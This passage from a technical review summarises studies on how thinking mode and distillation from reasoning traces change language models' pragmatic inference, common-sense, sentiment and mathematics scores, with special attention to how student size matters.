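Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same tendency in *Entertain, then Cancel* by varying how long a model thinks while keeping its weights fixed. Someone who says "some of the guests have arrived" usually implies that others have not, although the sentence would still be strictly true if all of them had. Likewise, "tea or coffee" usually implies not both. The researchers asked models what they would conclude about the speaker's beliefs from statements like these.

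Thinking made models read "some" or "or" more literally in 30 of the 40 open models, and in GPT-5. Four open models moved the other way. So did two versions of the newer DeepSeek-V4, at least for "some", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed direction depending on the answer format. But a more literal reading of these words did not mean worse understanding of conversation in general. For Qwen3-8B, thinking had these effects:

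| Kind of inference | Change with thinking (points) |
|---|---:|
| "Some" implies "not all" | −28.2 |
| "Or" implies "not both" | −36.4 |
| Figurative language | +10.7 |
| Indirect answers, such as "I have an exam tomorrow" to an invitation | +17.5 |
| Background assumptions, such as "Tom has stopped smoking" implying that he used to smoke | +22.2 |

The first two rows measure which of two defensible readings the model chose, and the other three measure accuracy. On a second set of indirect answers, the gain was only 6.5 points, which could be due to chance.

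Kou and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer, to see when its interpretation changed. It took "some" to mean "not all" in 35.8% of cases before any reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% once the reasoning was complete. The reasoning often included the everyday meaning first and then ruled it out because the sentence did not strictly entail it.

Training can shift the reading even when a model answers without reasoning first. In the Olmo 3 family, the base model favoured "not all" in 75.6% of direct answers. The share fell to 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base model. Reasoning traces are not the only possible cause of such a drop. In Tülu 3, another open family, the share fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference tuning, which trains a model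 to favour the better of two answers.

Thinking may be more useful when a speaker takes back an implication. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, using remarks from recorded phone calls. In one example, a remark that "some" places charge a tax is followed by a comment that they probably all do now. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B accepted the initial implication of "not all" less often (58.7% of the time, down from 89.1%), but it lowered its confidence in that implication after the follow-up more often (97.8% of cases, up from 67.4%). GPT-5.4 changed in the same directions, but by only three of the 46 items.

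The researchers also used a less formulaic set of 50 implications from phone calls. In one, a speaker's remark about living near a golf course suggests that they play there. A model had to accept the implication and then become less sure of it after hearing more, in this case that the speaker had no time. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 28% to 34% and left Qwen3-32B's at 40%, although the Qwen3 models could think for only 512 tokens. People scored 72%.

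## Distilled models compared by size

Whether imitating a larger model's reasoning traces helps a student model on general questions depends heavily on the student's size. In the best-controlled comparison, the smallest students did worse when trained on traces than students of the same size trained on direct answers. The difference was small somewhere between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and larger students did better with traces. In studies of released models, some students well above that size also got worse, mostly on simple tasks.

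### One teacher, two kinds of answer

Boizard and colleagues first published their comparison in September 2025 as *When Does Reasoning Matter?* and later revised it as *Scale or Reason?*. Their teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a hybrid with 235 billion parameters, generated both the reasoning traces and the direct answers. At each of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 base model on the traces and another on the direct answers. Neither copy had any reinforcement learning.

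The two kinds of answer can differ greatly even on an easy prompt. One prompt contains a passage about a Canadian lottery that started in 1982 and asks whether the passage shows that the lottery was popular in the 1970s. The direct answer is "no" with a short explanation. The trace includes a restatement of the request, a search for the dates and a plan for the reply, followed by a longer version of the same answer. On one mathematics problem, the direct answer has 2,806 characters and the trace has 26,747.

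The researchers used a general set of 1.3 million prompts, covering general knowledge, common-sense questions, code and mathematics, and a mathematics set of 300,000 prompts. They trained separate students on each set, for a total of four students of each size.

### General multiple-choice questions

Three of the tests, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and MMLU-misc, cover general knowledge and common sense. OpenBookQA combines elementary science with everyday knowledge, and MMLU-misc, the miscellaneous part of the MMLU exam, resembles a general-knowledge quiz. The table shows how many points higher or lower the student trained on traces scored than its direct-answer counterpart, averaged over the three tests.

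| Student size (parameters) | General prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | −6.1 | −14.9 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | −8.1 |
| 3 billion | +3.6 | −0.5 |
| 7 billion | +5.2 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.7 |

With general prompts, learning traces clearly hurt only the smallest student. With mathematics prompts, it also hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter student, and it began to help only somewhere above 3 billion parameters. If the researchers used the full test sets, two equally good students could differ by about 3 points by chance. The differences of −0.2 and −0.5 could therefore be due to chance, and the gain of 3.6 points is only just large enough to be convincing.

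The subject of the training material cannot explain the losses in the mathematics column, because both sibling models trained on the same problems. Training on direct answers to those problems did not cause the losses, so something about the reasoning traces must have. The traces gave the student far more text to learn from, but that did not make up for the losses.

Mathematics traces lowered scores more than general ones, which suggests that the subject also makes a difference. But the two columns are harder to compare because the general set has more than four times as many prompts, and a student's scores can fall early in training and recover later.

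Training on traces could lower a student's score in two ways. It could damage what the student knows, or it could leave that knowledge intact but teach the student to write long working that leads it to a wrong answer. The experiment measures both effects together because a student trained on traces also writes them during the test. Some of the gap could also come from responses without a valid answer, which the judges counted as wrong.

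The temperature used to generate answers may have put the small students at a disadvantage. In the first version of the paper, the researchers generated the students' answers at a temperature of 1, where a model picks each word, including unlikely ones, with the probability it assigns to that word. They had generated the teacher's traces at 0.6, which favors likely words more. A long answer gives a small model more chances to pick a bad word, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap.

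The averages may also hide differences between the tests. Boizard and colleagues plot the WinoGrande and OpenBookQA results separately but don't give the numbers. Only WinoGrande is purely a test of common sense, so the loss on common sense may differ from the 14.9-point loss on the average.

### Worse than a sibling or worse than before

The differences so far are between students trained from the same base model. If the base model scores 40%, its direct-answer student 50% and its reasoning student 44%, the reasoning student is 6 points below the direct-answer student but 4 points above the base model.

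The study includes scores for the base models before distillation, but the researchers showed those models three worked examples before every question and showed the students none. A student could score below its base model simply because it had no examples.

A second stage of training gives more direct evidence that very small models can lose abilities. Boizard and colleagues took students that had already learned from general traces and trained them further on mathematics traces. Students with more than 3 billion parameters became better at mathematics and kept their general abilities. The student with 0.5 billion parameters got worse in all areas, including mathematics. The researchers conclude that it lacked the capacity for difficult reasoning tasks.

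Switching the second stage to direct answers to mathematics problems did not repair the damage. Students that had first learned general reasoning did no better, and at smaller sizes often did worse, than students trained on direct answers in both stages.

### Open answers

Boizard and colleagues also tested the students on general tasks without answer options, using IFEval, CoQA and SQuAD. The last two consist of questions about a passage. Traces from the general set helped considerably on these tests. In the original results, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters came close to a direct-answer student with 14 billion.

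Mathematics traces had the opposite effect, lowering scores on open answers at every size in the revised results. The first version of the paper had reported an advantage for the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, so its loss is less certain than those of the smaller students.

A larger student can gain on multiple-choice questions and lose on open ones after the same training. At 7 billion parameters, training on mathematics traces raised the multiple-choice average by 6.6 points but lowered the open-answer average. One possible reason is that open-answer tasks such as finding a phrase in a passage or obeying a word limit require little reasoning, while mathematics traces teach a student to keep reasoning. None of the open-answer tests measures common sense, however, so they cannot show how these students would handle everyday questions without answer options.

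### The same computing budget

Learning from and writing reasoning traces takes more computing than answering directly, so a fair comparison for a small reasoning model may be a larger model that answers directly. Boizard and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with the number of calculations it needed. A model is on the efficiency frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other model is more accurate for the same amount of computing or less.

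According to the revised summary by Boizard and colleagues, direct-answer students were on or near this frontier in most cases. Reasoning students reached it only on open-answer tasks, and only with at least 7 billion parameters.

On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning took about 10 to 15 times as much computation per question as answering directly. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a direct answer from a 14-billion-parameter model takes about five times as much as one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Someone who could run either would usually do better with direct answers from the larger model than with reasoning from the smaller one. But a phone with little memory may not be able to run the larger model, and then the comparison at equal size matters more.

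Students that learned direct answers first and traces afterwards got most of the accuracy gain when 25% to 50% of their training examples were traces, and this took much less computing than using traces for every prompt. In the first version of the paper, scores on general multiple-choice tests improved little beyond 25%. The smallest student was again an exception and scored highest on these tests with no traces.

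Mixing both kinds of answer from the start was less reliable. Once reasoning traces made up more than half of the examples, the students abruptly began to write long reasoning for most questions. Their scores also varied much more with the proportion of traces, particularly on open answers.

The students' wrong answers tended to be longer than their correct ones. Boizard and colleagues tried stopping the students after a fixed number of tokens, which saved computation but lowered accuracy too much to improve the trade-off between the two. Raising the limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens improved accuracy on some mathematics tests. Long answers therefore seem to be partly a sign that the question was hard for the student.

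### DeepSeek's released students

The first comparisons of small reasoning models used DeepSeek's distilled models. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested them on 678 practical questions, mostly in Chinese, in five categories. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers work for the telecommunications company China Unicom and wanted to help users choose a model.

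The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 212% higher than the instruction-tuned model it was compared with, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 68% higher. These gains are weak evidence against the idea that small students suffer most, because the comparison models at these two sizes were specialists in mathematics and did very badly on general tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter student still scored below 60 out of 100 in four of the five categories.

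The comparisons from 8 billion parameters upwards use general models and are more informative. All four students improved at logical reasoning, but some got worse at language tasks:

| Student | Categories with lower scores than the original |
|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Text understanding, information extraction, text generation |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Text understanding, information extraction, text generation |
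| Qwen, 32 billion | Text understanding |
| Llama, 70 billion | Task planning |

Larger students have fewer losses, which fits the controlled experiment, although the students also come from two model families. Changes can vary by task within a single model. The 14-billion-parameter student's logic score rose from the 60–75 band to the 80–85 band, while its scores for text understanding and information extraction fell from the 75–80 band to the 60–75 band.

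Zhao and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty and found that reasoning training helped most on hard questions and sometimes lowered scores on easy ones. This matters for common sense because many common-sense questions are easy for people and for ordinary models.

A loss at these sizes is avoidable. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.6% higher overall than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. It also did best of all 22 models on the questions labelled as common sense, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 itself. QwQ-32B and the student have the same size and base model, so something about their training must make a difference.

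People who run small models at home often use compressed versions, which store each parameter in about 4 bits. Zhao and colleagues found that compression lowered reasoning models' overall scores by 1.9% on average but their logic scores by 6.5%. Compression returned the 14-billion-parameter distilled model's logic score to the same band as the original model's. A user of that version would get the distilled model's weaker language skills without most of its improvement in logic.

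### Recognising feelings in text

Sentiment analysis means judging the attitude or emotion in a text. It is close to social common sense, since most adults can tell whether a film review is favourable. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) uses it to compare the effect of distillation with the effect of switching thinking on, two effects that researchers often conflate.

The three tests sort text into increasingly fine categories. IMDB film reviews are either positive or negative, Amazon product reviews have five levels, and GoEmotions has 27 emotions, such as disappointment and annoyance. Results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows the change in points, measured with no worked examples in the prompt.

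| | Two options | Five levels | 27 emotions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **DeepSeek student compared with its original** | | | |
| Llama, 8 billion | −5.3 | −8.9 | −6.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | −1.5 | −12.8 | −3.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | −1.8 | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama, 70 billion | −0.9 | −18.4 | −4.6 |
| Average | −2.4 | −8.7 | −3.7 |
| **Thinking on compared with off** | | | |
| Granite 3.3, 2 billion | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
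| Qwen3, 4 billion | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
| Magistral, 24 billion | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |

The distilled students' scores fell on average on all three tests, while turning thinking on made little difference on the two simpler tests and helped on the third. Thinking before answering is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the students' lower scores. However, the two halves of the table cover different models, so the gap between the averages does not isolate the harm done by distillation.

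Turning thinking on lowered the scores of the two smallest models in the table by 10.2 and 6.0 points on the five-level test, and the 2-billion-parameter model was the only one it made worse on the 27-emotion test. Among the distilled models, the smallest lost most on film reviews and emotions, but the largest lost most on the five-level test.

According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek made the students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters from base models, so the instruction-tuned models they are compared with were tuned separately from the same base models. The 70-billion-parameter student started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, so its loss of 18.4 points is a change from before to after distillation, and it shows that a large student can get worse too.

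Huang and Wang argue that reasoning becomes more useful as tasks become more complex. The thinking-mode results partly support this, because the clearest gains are on the test with 27 emotions. The evidence from distillation is weaker. The average loss they report falls from 5.9 points on film reviews to 2.0 on emotions, but the film-review figure includes a drop of 19.9 points between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Without that pair, the four distilled students lost more on emotions than on film reviews. The tests also use different kinds of text, so the number of options may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

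The models' answers suggest one way that reasoning goes wrong. When a review was clearly positive, a model would often look for something negative, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change its verdict as a result. The same habit can help a model distinguish disappointment from sadness, where small details matter.

Huang and Wang also put up to 50 labelled examples in the prompt and recorded each model's best score. Some of the losses disappeared, so those losses do not reflect a failure to understand the text. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 99.3 on film reviews, and the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students overtook their originals on the 27-emotion test by 3.2 and 4.8 points. On the two simpler tests, every distilled student still scored below its original. The prompt also required a strict data format, so weaker instruction following may have contributed to the students'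 low scores.

### Distillation without long traces

If small models were simply bad at learning from larger ones, ordinary distillation should hurt them too. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested this in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* on eight question sets, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA. Their student models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers without writing out any reasoning.

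The comparison covers three distillation methods. In the simplest, the student learns to imitate text written by the teacher. In the second, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The third also trains the student to match these probabilities, but the student writes about half of the training text itself. Each distilled student has a counterpart that learned from the reference answers without a teacher.

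For each student, the table averages the paper's individual scores across all combinations of teacher and method. The first number in each pair is for the sibling model without a teacher.

| Student | Training runs | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA | All eight tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 9 | 47.9 → 51.8 | 59.4 → 63.8 | 52.9 → 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 | 48.2 → 56.2 | 48.4 → 62.4 | 48.0 → 57.8 |
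| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 9 | 59.5 → 60.4 | 75.0 → 78.7 | 69.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6 | 68.9 → 71.7 | 82.6 → 86.2 | 77.3 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3 | 66.0 → 70.3 | 74.2 → 77.7 | 71.3 → 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3 | 74.4 → 78.7 | 89.4 → 90.3 | 83.3 → 84.6 |

The two smallest students gained the most, the reverse of the pattern with long traces. Ramesh and colleagues report gains from the best run, which are larger than the average gains. The 0.5-billion-parameter student, for example, gained 7.8 points in its best run and 4.4 points on average, but all nine of its runs beat the sibling.

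Ordinary distillation also failed in four of the 33 runs, where the student scored lower than its sibling on average. Three of these runs used the 1.5-billion-parameter student and one used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. The Qwen student scored 11.7% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer there, since its average on the other seven tests was slightly higher than its sibling's. In one of the three failed 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the student also scored below chance on HellaSwag, but it did worse than its sibling on most of the other tests too.

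A more accurate teacher did not reliably produce a better student, but a teacher that had not been trained on the relevant kind of question could lower the student's performance by as much as 40%. All the teachers in the table had first been trained on common-sense questions.

The student models' 15,000 training examples came from the same eight datasets as the test questions. The results therefore show that a small model can learn common-sense answers from a larger one, but not that ordinary distillation on mathematics would leave common sense unharmed. Boizard and colleagues' direct-answer students are better evidence on that point, since they were trained on mathematics and still did better than the small students trained on reasoning traces.

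Even after practising on WinoGrande questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Boizard and colleagues used the same base model in their controlled experiment, so their smallest student, which had the largest loss, probably had almost no WinoGrande ability to lose. If its WinoGrande score did not fall, its scores on the other two tests must have fallen by an average of about 22 points to produce the 14.9-point average loss. If its WinoGrande score did fall, it must have dropped below chance, most likely because the student failed to give an answer. In either case, little of the loss at this size would be lost common sense of the kind that WinoGrande measures.

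## How small models learn from long reasoning traces

A small model trained on long reasoning traces quickly learns the teacher's style but needs far more training to learn the teacher's skill. In mathematics, where researchers have studied this most closely, accuracy often falls after the first few thousand traces and recovers with more. Some of the smallest models never regain their original scores by imitation alone.

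For each token of a trace, the student receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the teacher's actual choice:

penalty for a trace = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A token to which the student assigned 90% probability adds 0.11 to the penalty, while one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something else. During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own, including any mistakes.

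### The fall and the recovery

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, measured how the number of traces affects accuracy. They trained separate copies of nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's correct mathematics traces. They then averaged each copy's accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another American competition.

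After training on 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy fell to about a quarter of its original level. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, but it passed its original score with 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to get slightly above its starting point. Two of the smallest models still scored below their starting points after training on all 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B dropped from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B dropped from 24% to 15%. Answers became much longer after the first 8,000 traces, then shortened as accuracy recovered.

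The runs differed in batch size and number of passes as well as number of traces. The students with 8,000 traces made four passes in batches of 8, for 4,000 updates. Those with 220,000 made two passes in batches of 128, for about 3,400 updates. The learning rate was the same, but the smaller batches made the updates much noisier, which may account for part of the fall. The large runs also processed about 14 times as many traces, counting repeats. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the students needed more problems or just more training.

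Training repeatedly on the same reasoning traces can help a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed training at 51,200 updates of one trace each. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained for one pass on 51,200 different traces averaged 17% on AIME and graduate science questions, while a copy trained for 32 passes on 1,600 traces averaged 39%. The model trained for one pass often failed to stop, finishing only 24% of its answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Ren and colleagues found a similar benefit from repetition in a 14-billion-parameter model.

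Repetition has a limit, which may be lower for small models. Qwen3-4B, the smallest student that Kopiczko and colleagues tested, peaked at an average of 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128. Nobody in either study tried heavy repetition on a 1-billion-parameter model, so Gemma-3-1B might have recovered with a different schedule.

### Style before skill

Luo and colleagues propose two causes for the fall, one leading to the other. The first is that a student learns the surface features of long reasoning before it learns to reason well. To test this, they used a list of phrases and a second language model to identify replies in which a model reflected on its own work, for example by rechecking a result. In the Qwen models, the share of such replies rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, replies with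 reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

The style clearly changes, but the link to lower accuracy is less clear. Hard problems may produce both reflection and long answers. The 2,000-token difference also persisted at every amount of training, even where accuracy had recovered, so reflection cannot be harmful in itself.

Changes in individual words also suggest that small models learn style first. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, took answers from a trained 3-billion-parameter student and checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word at the same point. The biggest changes were in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". The training penalty would be expected to have this effect, because an instruction-tuned model rarely produces "wait" in the middle of an answer. The penalty there is therefore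 large at first, and the same correction is repeated across many traces.

Models can also reflect without making progress. In *ReEfBench*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required up to 11 layers of inference. They counted a reflective sentence as effective only if a new or deeper correct inference followed soon after, for example within five sentences. On easier puzzles, Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters reflected more often but less effectively than their 32-billion-parameter teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student kept up with the teacher.

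On the hardest puzzles, turning thinking on more than doubled Qwen3-4B's output, from about 700 tokens to 1,700, but the average depth of its correct inferences went from 4.7 layers to 4.4. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote 6,000 tokens and reached a depth of 4.8, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,700 and reached 9.0. These models are larger than the ones that declined most in mathematics, but they show the same mismatch between reasoning style and reasoning skill.

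### The arithmetic test

The second proposed cause is error accumulation. A longer response has more steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. Competition problems are a poor test of this because a model can also fail by misreading the question or choosing the wrong method. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. The starting numbers ranged from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result was a whole number.

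Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30% after training on 8,000 traces, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Most other models also got worse and wrote more, then improved when trained on more traces. The exceptions were the two smallest Llama models, which had scored below 20% before training.

One problem shows what could go wrong:

(14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60

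The original Qwen2.5-3B worked through the problem briefly and gave the correct answer, 11,440. The copy trained on 8,000 traces correctly reached 11,250 after subtracting 11, but when it added 50 as the first step of adding 59, it wrote 11,290 instead of 11,300. That error of 10 carried through the rest of the calculation. The model then tried another route, made a different mistake and got 11,340. It returned to the first calculation, repeated the faulty addition, marked it "Correct" and answered 11,430. The copy trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work several times, but it got the right answer.

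An early mistake spoiled the final answer here. But the original model had added 59 to 11,250 correctly in a single step, so the training had also made the student worse at easy addition. The same problem affects the whole test, because training changed both the length of the answers and the quality of each step, and either change could lower accuracy. Errors can also make answers longer, as when the student kept writing because its two results disagreed.

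To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare answers that differ in length but not in the reliability of each step. For instance, they could have the original model spell out every addition in smaller parts, without further training. The arithmetic test rules out misunderstood questions as the main cause of the fall, but it does not show that the extra length caused it.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

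Reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage if the student model has first been trained on enough traces. Luo and colleagues compared three starting points for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters: no traces, 8,000 traces and 128,000 traces. Each model was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

During reinforcement learning, models that started from 8,000 traces stayed less accurate and more verbose than those that started from none. Models that started from 128,000 traces improved faster and finished well ahead. This was true even of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which the traces alone had made worse. Its accuracy rose by more than 60% and ended 13% above the baseline. These appear to be relative gains, so if the baseline is the original model's 14%, the final score would be only about 16%.

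Early in reinforcement learning, answers from the students trained on traces quickly became shorter. Training stopped every attempt at 8,192 tokens, and any attempt without an answer by then received no reward, which strongly favored finishing within the limit.

### Long traces against short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues compared long traces with short solutions to the same problems. They trained ten instruction-tuned students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on problems from a set of 7,500. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote the long traces, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B wrote the short solutions. The researchers used only problems that both teachers had solved. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

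| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8% | 19.5% | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.1% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 31.5% | +3.7 |
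| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while all five larger ones did better with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter student is especially solid, because the student scored 7 to 11 points lower with long traces on four of the five tests and scored zero with both kinds of training on the fifth. The difference for the 3-billion-parameter Llama is too small to mean much.

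The researchers also compared a large teacher with a small one, using ordinary solutions from both. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 3.5 points lower after learning from the 72-billion-parameter teacher than after learning from the 3-billion-parameter one. Most of that gap comes from the AMC test, where the 12.5-point difference is five questions out of 40. With pairs of teachers from the Gemma and Llama families, the same student scored less than a point lower with the larger teacher. The evidence that long traces harm small models is therefore stronger than the evidence that large teachers do.

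The gap also depends on what the student already knows. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so unfamiliar subject matter may make long traces harder to learn from. Base models generally had a larger gap than instruction-tuned ones.

These students had only 7,500 problems, which is in the range where Luo and colleagues found the greatest losses. The gap might narrow with more traces, but Boizard and colleagues used far more material and still found that the smallest students did better with direct answers. Developers of new training methods are still trying to close the gap. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes students that repeat themselves or run out of space after copying long traces, and proposes teaching them to compress the reasoning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) attributes part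 of the difficulty to the teachers, because reinforcement learning rewards them for solving problems and not for writing solutions that a small model can follow.

### Mixing long and short traces

Li, Yue and colleagues' remedy, Mix Distillation, gives the student one long trace for every four short solutions. It worked better than either kind alone for both students they tried it on:

| Student | Long only | Short only | Mixed |
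|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.1% | 35.1% |

Answers averaged 1,249 tokens after mixed training, compared with 3,385 after training on long traces and 576 after training on short solutions. In one example, the student trained on long traces repeated itself without stopping, and the one trained on short solutions got the answer wrong. The student trained on the mix tried another method and got the right answer. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportions raised the Qwen student's average to 45.8%.

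The improvement over short solutions is modest. For the Qwen student, more than half of it comes from three extra correct answers on the 40-question AMC test. Its gain on MATH, from 61.0% to 64.7%, is more convincing because that test is much larger. The researchers chose the one-to-four ratio because it did best on these same five tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

Other evidence on mixing is less encouraging. Boizard and colleagues' smallest student did best on general questions when its training included no long traces. Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained for both long and short answers stopped extending their reasoning on hard puzzles sooner than versions trained only to think at length. The two kinds of model also differ in other parts of their training, and the clearest example has 235 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence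 about a 3-billion-parameter student.

### Whether the old ability survives

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, offer evidence that a student can keep its old ability even when long traces lower its scores. They trained three instruction-tuned students, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on mathematics solutions from three pairs of teachers. Each pair combined a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one by blending their weights:

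teacher's weights = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × instruction-tuned model

At λ = 0 the teacher writes long traces, and at λ = 1 it writes short solutions. The researchers tested six values of λ and, within each pair, kept only problems that the teacher solved at every value. They tested 54 combinations of teacher pair, student and λ. In 41 of them, the student scored lower than before training, sometimes even after learning from short solutions.

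They then looked at how training had changed the students' weights. Students of teachers that still wrote long reasoning had some directions of change in common. Kim and colleagues removed the part of the change that lay along those directions, without any retraining:

edited change = original change − its part along the shared directions

The table gives averages over the nine combinations of student and teacher pair on 200 questions from MATH-500.

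| Student | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 26.9% | 813 |
| After short solutions | 24.3% | 1,218 |
| After long traces | 13.9% | 4,820 |
| After long traces, answers stopped early | 16.0% | 1,076 |
| After long traces, shared directions removed | 24.7% | 1,075 |

Removing the shared directions restored most of the lost accuracy, so the students had not lost their mathematical ability. Stopping the answers at about the same length barely helped, which suggests length alone was not the problem. With two of the three teacher pairs, though, removing the directions brought accuracy to within 1.3 points of the untrained student's, so it may simply have undone most of the training.

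Much of the original loss came from answers that never ended. Students trained on long traces got stuck in loops in 14% to 80% of their responses, depending on the combination. In eight of the nine combinations, the answers they finished were correct more often than those of students trained on short solutions, although they tended to finish answers to easier problems. Kim and colleagues used at most 2,261 training problems, so their students may not have had enough training to recover.

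### From mathematics to common sense

Luo and colleagues and Li, Yue and colleagues tested only mathematics, so applying their findings to common sense is an inference. The inference is partly reasonable because the habit of writing "wait" and starting again is not specific to mathematics, and a student model that cannot stop will fail on any subject. But an everyday question usually needs fewer steps than a competition problem, so the student has less reason to write at length and fewer chances to make a mistake. The losses could therefore be smaller or have a different cause.

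A newer experiment that includes common sense suggests the opposite. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a base model, on about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. Two other models shortened the traces to roughly 9% to 21% of their original length, and separate students learned from these versions. The tests covered mathematics, science, medicine and common sense (including CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA).

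| Teacher and parameters adjusted | Full traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B, a small added set | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, all | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a small added set | 56.9% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all | 57.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |

Full traces worked best in every case, even though this student is well below the size at which short solutions worked better in mathematics. Several differences could explain this. The student is a newer model, it was trained on dozens of times as many traces as the student models in Li, Yue and colleagues' study, and its short traces were another model's summaries, which may have left out useful steps. The training questions were also broader. More than half were medical, and about 3% came from CommonsenseQA itself.

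These overall scores show that a very small model can learn more from long traces than from short ones when it has enough of them. Moderately long traces may still suit it best. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were about half as long as Qwen's, and the 0.8-billion-parameter students trained on them scored 4 to 5 points higher than those trained on Qwen's. A 9-billion-parameter student did about equally well with either teacher. The scores do not isolate common sense or show whether any student improved on the original model.

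## Whether early errors compound in longer reasoning

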